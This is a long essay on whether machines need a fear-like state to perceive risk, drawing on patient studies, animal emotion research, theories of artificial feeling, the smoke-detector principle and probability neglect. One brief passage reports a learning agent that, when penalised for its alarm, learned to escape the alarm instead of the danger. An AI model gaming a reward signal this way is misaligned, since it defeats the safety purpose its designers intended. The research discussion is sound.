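Later work has not settled the matter. In a critical review, Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence say the evidence for the hypothesis comes largely from the gambling task, but Bechara and colleagues say the main evidence comes from other studies of patients. *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge* (2013) reports that healthy players learned after they gained knowledge of the game, not after their bodies responded differently to good and bad decks. *How Neurobiology Elucidates the Role of Emotions in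 Financial Decision-Making* (2021) still cites the patients as evidence that sound financial decisions require emotion. The claim about unconscious guidance is now weaker, but researchers still need to explain why some patients choose badly even when they know better.

### When less emotion pays

Bechara and colleagues acknowledge that patients without normal emotional reactions sometimes decide better than healthy people. Shiv, Loewenstein, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues reported an example in *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion* (2005). Each participant started with $20 and could invest $1 in each of 20 rounds. If they invested, a coin toss decided whether they lost the dollar or received $2.50.

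An invested dollar is worth $1.25 on average, so a risk-neutral player invests every time, expects to finish with $25, and has only about a 13% chance of finishing with less than the original $20. The 15 patients with damage in brain areas involved in emotion invested in about 84% of rounds, compared with 58% for the 19 healthy participants. The healthy participants became especially reluctant to invest after a loss, although one coin toss doesn't affect the next. Seven patients with damage elsewhere in the brain behaved much like the healthy participants.

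The patients finished with $25.70 on average and the healthy participants with $22.80. More than half of that gap was probably luck, because investing in an extra 26% of the rounds should add only about $1.30. The groups were also small, and a larger independent study is needed to establish how big the difference in behaviour is.

A single disposition could explain why this kind of patient does badly in one game and well in the other. Someone who gives too little weight to possible losses will do badly when the risky option is worse, as with decks A and B, and well when it is better, as with the coin. The patients' success at investing is therefore weak evidence that they judged the gamble more accurately. *Emotions and Cognition in Financial Decision-Making* (2021) describes a trading simulation in which Hinvest and colleagues measured the skin responses of non-professional investors and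 found that whether emotion helped or hurt depended on how the market behaved.

### From damaged brains to other designs

Emotion normally helps the human brain turn a judgment about danger into action. Brain damage in S.M. and the gambling patients can show how much their brains relied on emotion to do this, but not that every design must rely on it. Similarly, a cyclist whose brake cable has been cut can see a lorry ahead and squeeze the lever, but the bicycle won't stop. Other bicycles have no brake cable and stop when the rider pedals backwards.

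A machine would have the patients' difficulties if its estimate of danger could affect its actions only through a separate signal and it lost that signal. It would still estimate the danger, but the estimate wouldn't affect what it did. The robot that compares 4.9 for the underpass with 4 for the detour isn't built this way, because the chance of a flood is already part of the number it uses to choose a route. Removing an alarm from this robot wouldn't change its choice, and it couldn't rate the water as too risky by its own standard and still drive in.

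Other machines could report a danger correctly and still fail to avoid it. If one part of a robot writes hazard reports for a human operator and another part steers, the robot might correctly report deep water while driving into it. Its designers could add an alarm that connects the two parts, or they could feed the hazard estimate straight into the steering. The human cases would favour the alarm only if the direct connection were too slow or needed too much computation, and none of these studies tested that.

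The inference also assumes that the ability to estimate risk remains without fear. S.M.'s trouble noticing threats suggests that this may not be entirely true even in humans, because fear may help direct attention to the evidence. A machine would depend on its alarm in the same way if the alarm controlled where its cameras pointed, but not if the cameras always covered the whole street.

Like S.M. in the pet shop, the San Antonio car detected a danger and went ahead. But a car can do that because its software gives floods too little weight, because it underestimates the depth of the water, or because a link between detection and action is missing. Engineers with access to the car's software and records can check which of these happened, and they can rerun the same flood in simulation, changing one part at a time.

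## What would make a machine state equivalent to fear

LeCun and Hyvärinen could disagree about whether a machine has fear because they mean different things by the word. People who study animals have the same problem. *Animal emotion* shows that three definitions of emotion that researchers use can lead to different conclusions about which animals have emotions.

Suppose the delivery robot has a planner that compares routes and a separate alarm trained on the records of flooded robots. The alarm converts camera images and the reading from a moisture sensor in the motor housing into a number between 0 and 1. When the number passes 0.5, the robot stops, drops its plan and points its cameras at the water. Once the water is out of sight, the number halves every minute, and the robot drives slowly until it falls to 0.1. After an alarm of 0.8, that takes three minutes. The robot also saves the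 images from each alarm for further training.

Whether the alarm is functionally equivalent to fear depends on which of fear's causes and effects a machine must reproduce. Researchers have set at least four standards, and the strictest requires the machine to feel afraid.

### The narrow role

By the loosest standard, a state counts as fear if it predicts a bad outcome and steers the agent away from it. Hinton's account of embarrassment fits this standard, since he thinks a robot could have the emotion's cognitive side without its physiological side, the blush. His example of a frightened battle robot with an imitation amygdala may imply a stricter standard. LeCun finds the equivalent of fear in a critic that predicts bad outcomes.

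This standard captures what makes fear useful, because an animal that felt dread but never avoided anything would be no safer for it. But a satnav that predicts a traffic jam and chooses another road also meets the standard, if arriving late counts as a bad outcome.

### The broad role

In *Investigating Emotions as Functional States Distinct From Feelings*, Adolphs and Andler (2018) imagine alien scientists who land on Earth with no concept of consciousness. The aliens could explain a reflex by linking a stimulus directly to a movement. To explain more complex behaviour, such as an animal's response to predators, they would need to suppose that the animal has internal states, because many stimuli can produce the same state and that state can produce many responses. Adolphs and Andler expect some of these states to correspond roughly to our emotions. They define each emotion by what it does.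 They leave feelings aside as a matter of method, without denying that a full theory would have to explain them.

They accept that robots could in principle have emotions, but not every danger signal would count as one. They place emotions between reflexes and deliberation. A reflex takes one kind of input and gives one kind of output in a brief, fixed time, while deliberation has no preset limit on inputs, outputs or time. An emotion responds to a limited range of triggers, which learning can widen, lasts for a limited time, and leads to a limited range of actions. The robot's alarm falls between an automatic emergency brake, which is close to a reflex, and a planner that compares every route, which is close to deliberation.

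Adolphs and Andler also argue that an emotion is a state of the whole organism, so the amygdala can't implement one by itself. By the same reasoning, the state of the whole robot after the alarm has stopped its wheels, turned its cameras and suspended its plan is a better candidate for fear than a network inside it. Naming that network after fear or the amygdala doesn't make it fear.

Anderson and Adolphs (2014) offer a more specific test in *A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny*. They look for "emotion primitives", basic features that emotions share across species. *Integrative Model of Human-Animal Interactions* lists four. An emotion is positive or negative (valence), can be weak or strong (intensity, or scalability), tends to outlast its trigger (persistence), and can arise from different triggers and in different contexts (generalisation). A stronger emotion can also produce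 a different kind of behaviour. For example, an octopus relies on camouflage while a threat is distant, but squirts ink and jets away when the threat gets close.

Researchers can look for these features in animals that can't describe their feelings. *Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila* reports that the longer flies had been isolated, deprived of sex or subjected to mechanical shock, the more their behaviour in an open arena changed. Most of the treatments came before the test, so the effects outlasted the treatments. Anderson and Adolphs would not conclude that the flies were afraid, because they think an insect's emotion states need not match human categories such as fear and anger. So a machine state could have all four features and still not be fear. Adolphs and Andler would identify it as fear by its function, such as evading predators.

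The robot's alarm varies in strength and persists for a few minutes. It also generalises if it responds to a burst water main as well as to a flooded underpass. Whether it has negative valence is less obvious, because the number 0.8 has no valence in itself. But the robot withdraws when the number rises, as it would in a negative state.

Adolphs and Andler add that a state's function depends on its history. They claim that an exact molecular duplicate of a person would at first have no emotions, because nothing in its past would settle what its states were for. In a comment on their paper, the philosopher Andrea Scarantino objects that the aliens infer emotions from what people do now. The duplicate would do the same things, so by that method it should have the same emotions. This objection is persuasive for machines, since an engineer can find out what an alarm does without knowing where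 its software came from. History matters more in judging whether the alarm has gone wrong, because a robot that stops at every puddle is malfunctioning only if its alarm is meant to do something else.

### Something at stake for the agent

Suppose the designers remove the moisture sensor and retrain the alarm only on damage to parcels. The robot still stops, looks and stays cautious, so it fills the broad role as well as before. But the danger is now to someone else's property, and some people would say the robot has nothing to be afraid for.

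Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, sets out three levels that bear on this. At the lowest level, a system has representations of emotion concepts that affect its behaviour but come mainly from patterns in its training data. At the middle level, internal variables track conditions that the system needs to keep functioning, and changes in these variables directly alter what it does. Zare places robots organised around homeostasis here, citing Man and Damasio, and says they have real but momentary affect. The top level is emotional character, a stable set of dispositions such as courage.

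Zare gives three conditions for character:

1. Regulatory embodiment. Some internal variable, such as battery charge or sensor damage, must matter to the system's ability to continue. The system must monitor this variable, which must in turn shape its attention and actions.
2. Temporal continuity. Past episodes must change how the system evaluates new situations. It isn't enough for the system to look up an old event in a log.
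3. An integrated self-model. The system needs some lasting organisation that makes its states, history and values its own. This doesn't have to be conscious.

Fear doesn't require all three conditions. An agent that met only the condition about regulation could have something like fear in the moment, but repeated frights couldn't make it brave or timid.

Zare considers the objection that a text description of a low battery could play the same role as a real one if it changed the agent's planning in the same way. Zare replies that an agent can ignore, contradict or overwrite a description, but an empty battery limits what it can do regardless. Zare suggests testing this in software by giving an agent a limited number of tool calls. Researchers would compare an agent that runs out of calls with one that only reads that it has, to see whether the real shortage reorganises planning in a way the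 description doesn't.

However, regulation seems too low a standard for fear. A phone monitors its battery and, when the charge is low, dims its screen and suspends background tasks, but people don't think it is afraid. Zare could answer that the phone changes a few settings without redirecting its attention or choosing new actions, but that would make the standard a matter of degree.

The standard may also exclude too much if it requires the agent's own survival to be at stake, since parents fear for their children. Zare allows fear to concern what an agent values as well as what may happen to the agent. The robot that protects only parcels could then qualify, but only if the parcels' safety were a lasting value that shaped its perception and planning, rather than an instruction its owner could replace.

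Zare's framework also separates two ways in which fear can be inappropriate:

next state = F(current state, context)

action = π(current state, estimated context)

F describes how the agent's state changes, and its policy, π (pi), selects an action using the agent's estimate of the context, which may be wrong. One robot may stop at a puddle because it mistakes a reflection for depth, while another judges the depth correctly and stops anyway. They behave identically but need different repairs. Zare adds that the internal state alone can't show which response is appropriate, because people have to supply that standard.

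### The conscious experience

Most contemporary researchers accept that animals have emotions and disagree mainly about whether they have feelings, according to *My Fear Is Not, and Never Will Be, Your Fear*. LeDoux and Pine (2016), in *Using Neuroscience to Help Understand Fear and Anxiety*, reserve the word "fear" for what a person feels when a threat is present or imminent, and "anxiety" for what a person feels when the threat is uncertain or distant. They propose that largely nonconscious brain circuits control defensive behaviour and bodily responses, while other circuits, mainly in the cortex, produce the feeling, as they do every other kind of conscious experience. The defensive circuits contribute to the feeling only indirectly, for example by arousing the brain and body.

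LeDoux doesn't deny that something fills the broad role. *The risks of unconcern* quotes his description of an active survival circuit, which gives some responses priority, inhibits other activities, focuses attention and leads to learning. He could agree about everything the robot's alarm does and still dispute whether to call it fear.

LeDoux and Pine cite the experiments with threats too brief to notice and the panic of patients with amygdala damage. They also cite evidence that people's reports of fear correlate poorly with their behaviour and bodily responses, and that people with blindsight, who have no conscious vision in part of their visual field because of brain damage, respond defensively to threats there without feeling afraid.

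These findings are evidence against the idea that a single circuit always produces the feeling and the response together. They are weaker evidence against Adolphs' view that the feeling is one of several effects of a central state, because one effect can be blocked while others still occur. Similarly, a fire detector can sound the alarm but fail to call the fire brigade if the phone line is down.

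*The Danger of LeDoux and Pine's Two-System Framework for Fear* objects that if the two-system view were right, behaviour and bodily responses could not predict what people feel, yet studies using these measures have helped predict which treatments work. *A return to the psychiatric dark ages* similarly takes LeDoux and Pine to treat the responses and the feeling as independent. That overstates their position, because they accept that defensive circuits can influence the feeling.

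LeDoux later made his standard stricter. According to *Transcutaneous Auricular Vagus Nerve Stimulation to Improve Emotional State*, someone who recognises a snake as dangerous is not afraid until they also think that it could harm them. To feel fear, a robot would therefore have to be conscious and represent itself as the one in danger.

The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, by contrast, believed that basic emotions are felt in older parts of the brain below the cortex. *Affect before diagnosis*, which is sympathetic to his approach, concedes that nobody can demonstrate this empirically. So even people who agree that fear is a feeling would look for different things in a machine.

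### An agent designed to feel

Solms, Grimbly and colleagues share Panksepp's view that feelings such as hunger and pain are the most basic kind of consciousness (*Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, 2026). They are developing a program they think might have such feelings.

The agent lives in a very simple virtual world and has three competing needs. Simulators track its body and surroundings, which it cannot access directly. At each step it receives a few observations, infers what state it is in, and decides which need is most pressing given the opportunities it detects. It then chooses the action that minimises expected free energy, which is lower the more confident the agent is that it will survive. When it sees the result, it revises its confidence. The inside and outside of the agent can affect each other only through its observations and actions, which form a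 boundary called a Markov blanket.

Solms and colleagues keep the needs separate because an animal can't fully make up for one by meeting another. If 8/10 of overheating and 8/10 of suffocation added up to 16/20 of "total need", an animal in a burning building could lower its total by moving away from the flames while it ran out of air.

They argue that a state like this is a feeling, by which they mean a state that is good or bad from the agent's point of view, differs in kind from the agent's other needs, and takes priority when the agent is unsure how to meet it.

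Solms and colleagues consider a test that researchers use on animals. Zebrafish will return to a place where they received cocaine, although the drug doesn't nourish them, which suggests that they like how it feels. In an informal poll at a 2024 conference in Kathmandu, researchers on animal and artificial consciousness chose this as the most compelling single test. The agent's equivalent of cocaine would be signals that used to indicate it was meeting a need but no longer do. Solms and colleagues predict that the agent would keep going back for them. They report no measurements and describe the results as "putative".

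They also anticipate the objection that such behaviour would show only a hijacked reward signal. They reply that human addiction could be described the same way, and that the mechanism matters more than the behaviour. They describe a "zombie" agent that would pass the test without feeling anything, because a faulty sensor registers the cocaine as food. Passing the test would therefore not settle whether an agent feels anything, and the case for feeling depends on the mechanism.

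That case has a gap. Solms and colleagues point out that a lack of oxygen is bad for the animal in the burning building and not for the universe. But a drought is bad for a tree in the same sense, and many ordinary robots also have to infer their condition from poor sensors. It doesn't follow that the tree or the robots feel anything. Solms and colleagues conclude that such agents "feel their own uncertainty", but they explain in a footnote that the current agent does not observe or represent its uncertainty when it adjusts its behaviour. They could reply that being in the uncertain state is the feeling, whether or not the agent observes it, but a sceptic doubts that very claim.

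### One robot and four standards

The original delivery robot, with its moisture sensor in place, does well on every standard except the last.

| Standard | What fear requires | Does the robot's alarm meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow role | Predicting harm and steering away from it | Yes |
| Broad role | The narrow role plus lasting changes to attention, speed of decision, memory and readiness to act | Mostly, in a simple form |
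| Something at stake | A threat to the agent's own functioning, or to something it values, that changes what it does | Arguably, because flooding would disable its motors |
| Conscious experience | Feeling afraid | There is no evidence that it does |

A state can meet one standard without meeting the less demanding ones above it. If the alarm dropped to zero as soon as the water was out of sight, it would lose much of the broad role, but the motors would still be at stake. LeDoux and Pine point out that people can be afraid of not leading a meaningful life. That fear is conscious, but it needn't involve a threat to survival or the defensive responses that a predator provokes.

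### Whether the answer is trivial

*Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* explains that animal researchers often write "fear-like" to avoid taking a position on what animals experience. In an argument about whether machines need fear, the term can obscure a change in meaning. Someone may defend the claim by defining fear only by its function, then draw conclusions that would follow only if the machine had something closer to human fear.

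On the narrow standard, the claim that an agent needs fear to perceive risk is close to trivial, because any agent that perceives a risk and acts to avoid it already counts as having fear, and the word only adds a name. Emotion Researcher's *A Science of Emotion without Feelings* raises a similar worry about computational models. If a model reduces emotion to other variables, perhaps scientists could drop the word "emotion", unless feelings distinguish emotion from a collection of other processes.

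On the broad standard, the claim that an agent needs fear to perceive risk is substantial but unproven. An agent with unlimited computing power is a logically possible counterexample, and nobody has shown that a limited agent couldn't manage without fear if it had a good planner and a shield that blocks unsafe actions.

There are more direct objections to the other two standards. The expendable bomb-disposal robot can notice a threat to a bystander even though it has nothing of its own at stake, unless the bystander's safety counts as something it values. LeDoux and Pine's own evidence suggests that people can detect and respond to threats without conscious fear. If their interpretation is right, a basic form of risk perception doesn't require conscious fear.

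A functionalist can best reply that the important discovery is how fear's role has to be filled. Adolphs and Andler think animals needed internal states to link many kinds of stimuli to many kinds of responses. Suppose a robot faces 20 kinds of danger and has 10 ways of responding. Linking each danger directly to each response would take 200 connections. If every danger instead feeds into one shared state that controls every response, 30 are enough. The robot can also learn a new danger by adding a single connection, which gives it all ten responses. *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression* describes this architecture as common to emotions across species, though its extent varies.

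The reply turns a definition into a claim that engineers can test by building robots with and without the shared state. But a planner's expected value can also be a shared state, because every danger lowers it and it can affect every choice. The saving in connections is therefore a reason to represent danger in one place, but not for that representation to persist, seize attention or interrupt a plan.

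### Which standards matter morally

The narrow role isn't enough to make a state matter morally, since smoke alarms and satnavs have states that fill it and people have no obligations to either device. The broad role doesn't seem to be enough either, because a change in a robot's attention or driving speed doesn't harm the robot unless it has interests or feels something.

An agent that regulates its own survival comes closer, because it has something like an interest in continuing to exist. People dispute whether this interest matters morally. A plant also keeps itself alive, and many people would say that letting it wither doesn't wrong it. Zare says that emotional character alone would not give a machine moral status, which may depend on consciousness, interests, agency, vulnerability or some combination of these.

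The clearest case for moral concern is a machine that consciously feels fear and finds it unpleasant. Both conditions matter because fear can be felt without being unpleasant, as when some people enjoy being frightened on rollercoasters.

In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a global ban until 2050 on research that directly aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it, to avoid creating machines that suffer. He argued that a system can suffer if it is conscious, has a conscious model of itself, experiences some of its states as bad, and can't distance itself from those states because it can't recognise that its self-model is only a model. Nobody knows how to rule out suffering in every machine, and because software is easy to copy, one mistake could create suffering on an enormous scale.

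A small chance that a machine's alarms are felt is harder to dismiss when the machine can be copied. If a million delivery robots each have ten alarms a day, and engineers think there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the alarms are felt, the expected number of felt alarms is 1,000 a day. But the robots all run the same software, so the real number is probably either zero or ten million. As with a robot that has the wrong model of the underpass, the outcomes won't average out over many trips.

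Solms and colleagues hope to build a system that feels, which seems to be exactly what Metzinger wants to stop. They say that a wrong inference about its needs would register as distress, so if they are right, every failed run of the program would hurt the system.

One reply is that the scope of the ban depends on which theory of consciousness is true. On Solms and colagues' theory, a fairly simple agent with several needs and poor sensors might already feel something, whereas on LeDoux and Pine's, most current robots would feel nothing. If researchers "knowingly risk" consciousness whenever a serious theory implies that a machine might be conscious, the ban could cover much of robotics, including alarms that protect people. It might also prevent the experiments that would show which theory is right.

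Metzinger could answer that scientists can learn a lot from humans and animals first, and he does allow for revising the ban as evidence comes in. His argument is strong against projects that set out to create distress but weaker against the delivery robot, whose makers gain nothing if it feels afraid. They need it to stay out of deep water, and they can try to achieve that without giving it a lasting model of itself.

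## Which errors of fear come from the task and which from human history

A machine with a state that works like fear need not make every mistake that frightened people make. Some mistakes come from the task of dealing with uncertain danger, so any agent with that task is prone to them. Others come from having too little time or data. The rest come from human ancestry and the human body, which a machine built from scratch does not have.

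### What makes a fear irrational

People might call a woman's fear of a spider in her bath irrational for any of four reasons. The fear may be out of proportion to the danger, or she may feel it even though she knows the spider is harmless. It may make her choose badly, for example by jumping backwards onto a wet floor. Or it may cause too many false alarms, so that she screams at dark spots on the enamel.

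These faults can occur separately. A man who believes that every spider is deadly has an exaggerated fear, but it fits his beliefs. Someone who wrongly judges a neighbour's dog to be harmless may fear it against her judgement and be safer as a result. A person terrified of a spider may still put a glass over it and carry it outside.

Philosophers have written a good deal about fear that conflicts with judgement. They usually follow Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson in calling an emotion recalcitrant if it exists "despite the agent's making a judgment that is in tension with it" (quoted in iCog's blog post *The cognitive impenetrability of recalcitrant emotions*).

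It is hard to say how irrational this is. If fearing the spider included judging it dangerous, the woman would be contradicting herself, which seems too harsh a verdict. The philosopher Christine Tappolet compares emotions to perceptions, which would make the fear more like a visual illusion. Two equal lines can still look unequal after someone has measured them, and nobody thinks the viewer is irrational. But this comparison seems too lenient, since people do criticise themselves for fears they know to be groundless.

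Brady (2009), in *The irrationality of recalcitrant emotions*, judges the woman's fear less harshly than the first account but more harshly than the second. On his view, the fear inclines her to accept that the spider is dangerous, although she has already rejected this. It also wastes her attention and effort on a danger she doesn't believe she is in. Insuring a house you believe won't burn down is different, because the insurance still serves your financial security. An illusion doesn't hold the viewer's attention in the same way, or incline them to believe that the lines are unequal.

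A robot could have a similar conflict. Its planner might calculate that the crossing is safe because the water is five centimetres deep, while its alarm stays high and keeps the cameras on the water. Brady's complaint about waste would apply, because the cameras could be used to detect cyclists instead. His other complaint would apply only if the alarm also pushed the planner towards concluding that the crossing is unsafe, despite its calculation.

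In *Anxiety Disorders in Evolutionary Perspective*, the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse attributes recalcitrant fear in humans to evolution. He points out that natural selection can't start a design over from scratch. It left people with poorly integrated fast and slow routes to fear, so explaining that a spider is harmless does nothing to calm someone who fears it.

An engineer could let the planner switch the alarm off, but the alarm would then give no protection when the planner mistakenly classified the water as safe. A designer might therefore want some conflict between the alarm and the planner, even though it wastes attention.

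### When a false alarm is not an error

For a designer, the most important kind of irrationality is a bad choice given what the agent knew, and a false alarm is not necessarily an error by that standard.

If fleeing costs an agent 200 and an injury that it could have avoided costs 20,000, the agent should flee whenever

probability of danger × 20,000 > 200,

which means whenever the probability is above 1%. An agent that hears a noise with a 2% chance of being a predator should flee, although 98 times out of 100 it will have fled from nothing. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, gives the general rule: respond when the probability of danger exceeds the cost of responding divided by the cost of the harm. The name comes from the smoke alarms that people tolerate in their kitchens because missing a fire would be so much worse than being disturbed by toast.

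With a 1% threshold, 99% of responses to cues right at the threshold will be false alarms. Nesse applies this figure to all responses, but the agent also flees from noises that have a 50% chance of being a predator, and half of those alarms are true. Nesse is more careful in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, which says that 999 out of 1,000 flights are false alarms "at this response threshold", in an example where the harm is 1,000 times as bad as fleeing.

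How many alarms are false overall depends on how common danger is and how good the detector is. Take an agent that meets danger in 1% of situations. Its alarm detects 95% of the dangers and also goes off in 5% of safe situations. In 10,000 situations, it faces 100 dangers and detects 95 of them, but it also has 495 false alarms. The proportion of alarms that are true is

95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 16%.

The agent should still flee whenever the alarm goes off, since the 16% chance of danger is far above the 1% threshold. When the alarm is silent, the chance of danger is about 0.05%, so the agent should stay. The losses over 10,000 situations show how much the agent gains from the alarm, even though most of its alarms are false.

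| Policy | Times the agent flees | Injuries | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never flee | 0 | 100 | 2,000,000 |
| Always flee | 10,000 | 0 | 2,000,000 |
| Flee when the alarm goes off | 590 | 5 | 218,000 |
| Flee with a more sensitive alarm (99% detection, 10% false alarms) | 1,089 | 1 | 237,800 |

The more sensitive alarm prevents four more injuries, which avoids a loss of 80,000, but the extra fleeing adds a loss of 99,800. Its additional false alarms are therefore errors in a way that the first 495 are not.

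Most of these false alarms come from the task, because the agent is uncertain and a miss does more harm than a false alarm. Better information reduces them. If the agent could keep its 95% detection rate and cut false alarms to 1% of safe situations, nearly half of its alarms would be true. It could eliminate false alarms only if it could always tell safe situations from dangerous ones, or if it accepted more injuries.

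Human history causes additional false alarms. *Evolutionary psychiatry* argues that people have alarms suited to an ancestral world much more dangerous than the modern one. If danger in the example fell from 1 in 100 situations to 1 in 2,000 and the alarm stayed the same, only about 0.9% of alarms would be true. The agent would then do better to ignore its alarm, which is hard for a frightened person. A robot that learned in a city with frequent floods could have the same problem in a dry one, but engineers can retrain it without waiting for evolution.

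The smoke-detector principle doesn't show that people have the right amount of fear. Nesse thinks that people range from far too little anxiety to far too much, with a tendency towards too much, and says that nobody has the data to tell what level would have been best for our ancestors. Natural selection also favours whatever spreads genes, even when it makes people miserable, so the threshold that spreads genes best could still be bad for the person who has it.

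### Bad outcomes and their probabilities

The agent that fled from a 2% risk was using the probability, but frightened people often seem to give it too little weight. In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) argues that strong emotion makes people focus on how bad an outcome would be rather than how likely it is. Someone who strongly dislikes risk might reasonably pay $100 to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $900, but they should not pay the same amount to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance. Sunstein claims only that probability affects people less than standard theory predicts, not that they ignore it altogether.

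A well-known experiment on this, reported in Rottenstreich and Hsee's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), tested pleasure rather than fear. Forty people imagined choosing between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When the chosen prize was certain, 35% preferred the kiss. When there was only a 1% chance of getting it, 70% did. This suggested that a low probability reduces the appeal of an emotional prize less than it reduces the appeal of money.

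*Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated the experiment with 7,218 people and found a small effect in the opposite direction. When the kiss was certain, 51% of participants chose it, compared with 47% when it was unlikely. The later result deserves far more weight because it had so many more participants.

The evidence about unpleasant outcomes is better. In *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014) first asked 40 students how much they would pay to avoid each of 12 side effects of a drug. The students then chose between drugs with different risks, and between gambles in which they could lose the sums they had named. For example, a student might be willing to pay 20 Swiss francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. The student would then choose between a 15% chance of fever and a 10% chance of insomnia, and separately between a 15% chance of losing 20 francs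 and a 10% chance of losing 25. In both cases, the second option has the smaller expected loss, 2.50 francs against 3.

The students chose the option with the better average in 61.0% of the money problems but only 49.4% of the drug problems. They reversed their choice between a drug problem and its matching money problem 46.4% of the time. Pachur and colleagues found that people seemed to compare the worst outcomes and disregard the probabilities more often when choosing between side effects than when choosing between amounts of money. In a later study, people choosing between side effects also paid less attention to the probabilities on the screen.

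The prices may understate how bad the students thought the side effects were. Half of them would have paid no more than about 50 francs to avoid memory loss, which seems very little. If they thought it much worse than that price suggests, choosing the less frightening drug could have been sensible. Pachur and colleagues got similar results about the students' strategies when they replaced the prices with ratings of how upset each side effect would make them, which weakens this objection. But being upset isn't the same as being afraid, and none of the students risked having to take a drug.

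A strong reaction to an unlikely harm is not always a sign of probability neglect. Pachur and colleagues cite an experiment in which people waiting for an electric shock had much the same heart rate whether its probability was 50% or 100%. If the body can only prepare or not prepare, it should prepare in both cases, since both probabilities are far above any sensible threshold for doing so. It would be an error to react the same way to a probability of 0.001%.

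Limited time can produce that error without any emotion. An agent that can't work out the probabilities before it has to act might compare only the worst outcomes, and Sunstein accepts that this can be reasonable when nobody knows the probabilities. The students were given the probabilities, so their error seems to come from how people respond to upsetting outcomes.

A machine with no emotions could also neglect probability, even when it calculates correctly, because of how its designer measures risk. The delivery robot that judges routes by the average of the worst 5% of cases scores the underpass at −500 whether the chance of a flood is 5% or 50%, because floods fill the worst 5% either way.

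### Driving instead of flying

Neglecting probability is harmful if people escape one danger by accepting a larger one. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thinks this happened after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He uses the term "dread risk" for an unlikely event that kills many people at once. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006), he reports that Americans flew less after the attacks and that traffic on interstate highways increased for a year, which suggests that some people drove instead.

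His earlier estimate covered the last three months of 2001. According to Science News' *9/11's Fatal Road Toll*, 353 more people died in car crashes in those months than the average for the same months from 1996 to 2000, while 266 people died on the four hijacked planes. For the year from October 2001, the estimate is roughly 1,600 extra road deaths.

These numbers depend on an estimate of what would have happened without the attacks. If road deaths had been rising for other reasons, some of the 353 would have occurred anyway. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* argues that Gigerenzer's design can't test his hypothesis. National totals show that flying fell while driving and road deaths rose, but they don't show that the people who gave up flying drove more or were involved in the additional crashes. Drawing conclusions about individuals from group totals is called the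 ecological fallacy.

The reaction also varied from place to place, so a frightening attack is evidently not enough to make people drive more. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development describes later work by Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer on why road deaths increased more in some US states than in others, and why Spanish driving habits didn't change in the same way after the 2004 Madrid train bombings.

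Some of the people who did switch to driving may have chosen reasonably, given what they knew. In October 2001, nobody knew whether more hijackings would follow, so avoiding planes for a few weeks was easier to defend than avoiding them for a year. Sunstein adds that some people accept that the risk is tiny but refuse to fly because they expect to be anxious on the plane. For them, flying has a real downside, which the fear itself creates.

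A machine that feels nothing wouldn't have that reason to avoid flying. But its designers could give it a similar one by penalising it whenever its alarm goes off. It may then learn to escape the alarm instead of the danger, as one of Sanchez and colleagues' agents did.

Part of the reaction to the attacks probably comes from limited data. When people can't look up how common an event is, they often judge by how easily they can recall examples. Sunstein reports that people on flood plains are far less likely to buy flood insurance if there hasn't been a recent flood, and that the share of people with earthquake insurance jumps after an earthquake and then declines as memories fade. The learning agent that forgot about the cliff had much the same problem. An agent with a complete record would not need to rely on its most recent or vivid memories.

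Other causes are more particular to humans. *Do We Fear the Right Things?* suggests that we fear flying because our ancestry makes us afraid of heights and confinement, and that we also fear what we can't control. Driving feels safer than flying partly because the driver holds the wheel. This feeling is partly reasonable, since a careful driver can lower the risk but can't make other drivers careful.

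### Fear and anger

In 2001, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner reported that fear makes people's estimates of their own risk more pessimistic and anger makes them more optimistic, although both emotions are unpleasant. They compared people prone to fear with people prone to anger, and in one study they induced the two emotions. They linked the difference to how people see their situation, because fear goes with feeling uncertain and having little control, while anger goes with feeling certain and in control.

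If two people have the same evidence about a danger and one gives it a higher probability only because she is afraid of something else, her fear has distorted her estimate. This is hard to reconcile with the assumption that people simply judge how likely and how desirable each outcome is and combine the two. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) reports that nearly all theories of choice at the time made that assumption.

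Fear can be evidence. A hiker who is frightened because she heard a growl should raise her estimate of the chance that a bear is nearby, but the growl is already reason enough to do so. If she raises the estimate again because she notices she is frightened, she counts the growl twice. If she also raises her estimate of the chance of a plane crash, she is using evidence that has nothing to do with planes.

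A robot that used one shared alarm for every danger, to save connections, could make a similar mistake. After a flood, it might overestimate the chance of hitting a cyclist. That error would come from limited resources, and a robot with enough resources could keep a separate estimate for each danger.

The contrast with anger depends more on the emotions that people happen to have. Perhaps anger makes people underestimate risks because hesitating in a fight was dangerous. A delivery robot does not fight, and it can estimate the depth of water without a second state that makes it bold.

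### Snakes and guns

Human ancestry shows most clearly in what people learn to fear. Nesse describes experiments in which Susan Mineka and colleagues studied infant monkeys reared in a laboratory. At first, the monkeys happily reached across a toy snake to get banana. After they watched a single video of another monkey acting afraid of a snake, they developed a lasting fear of snakes. A similar video of a monkey acting afraid of a flower had no comparable effect.

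The monkeys had to learn to fear snakes, but they needed very little evidence to do so. Humans seem similarly ready to learn some fears. Nesse cites work by Arne Öhman and Mineka for the claim that people and animals learn to fear certain cues, such as snakes and spiders, more quickly than others. He once felt slightly uneasy about a webcam on a curved stand near his face, and the feeling went away when he bent the stand into a less snake-like shape.

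This readiness fits the modern world badly. *Do We Fear the Right Things?* says that snakes, lizards and spiders together kill only about a dozen Americans a year. Nesse thinks people fear guns, dirty needles, driving and electrical wires far too little, and that another 10,000 years of natural selection might make them fear these more. *Fear and Fitness* (Marks and Nesse, 1994) had already suggested that too little anxiety can also be a disorder, which doctors rarely see because people who have it don't ask for treatment.

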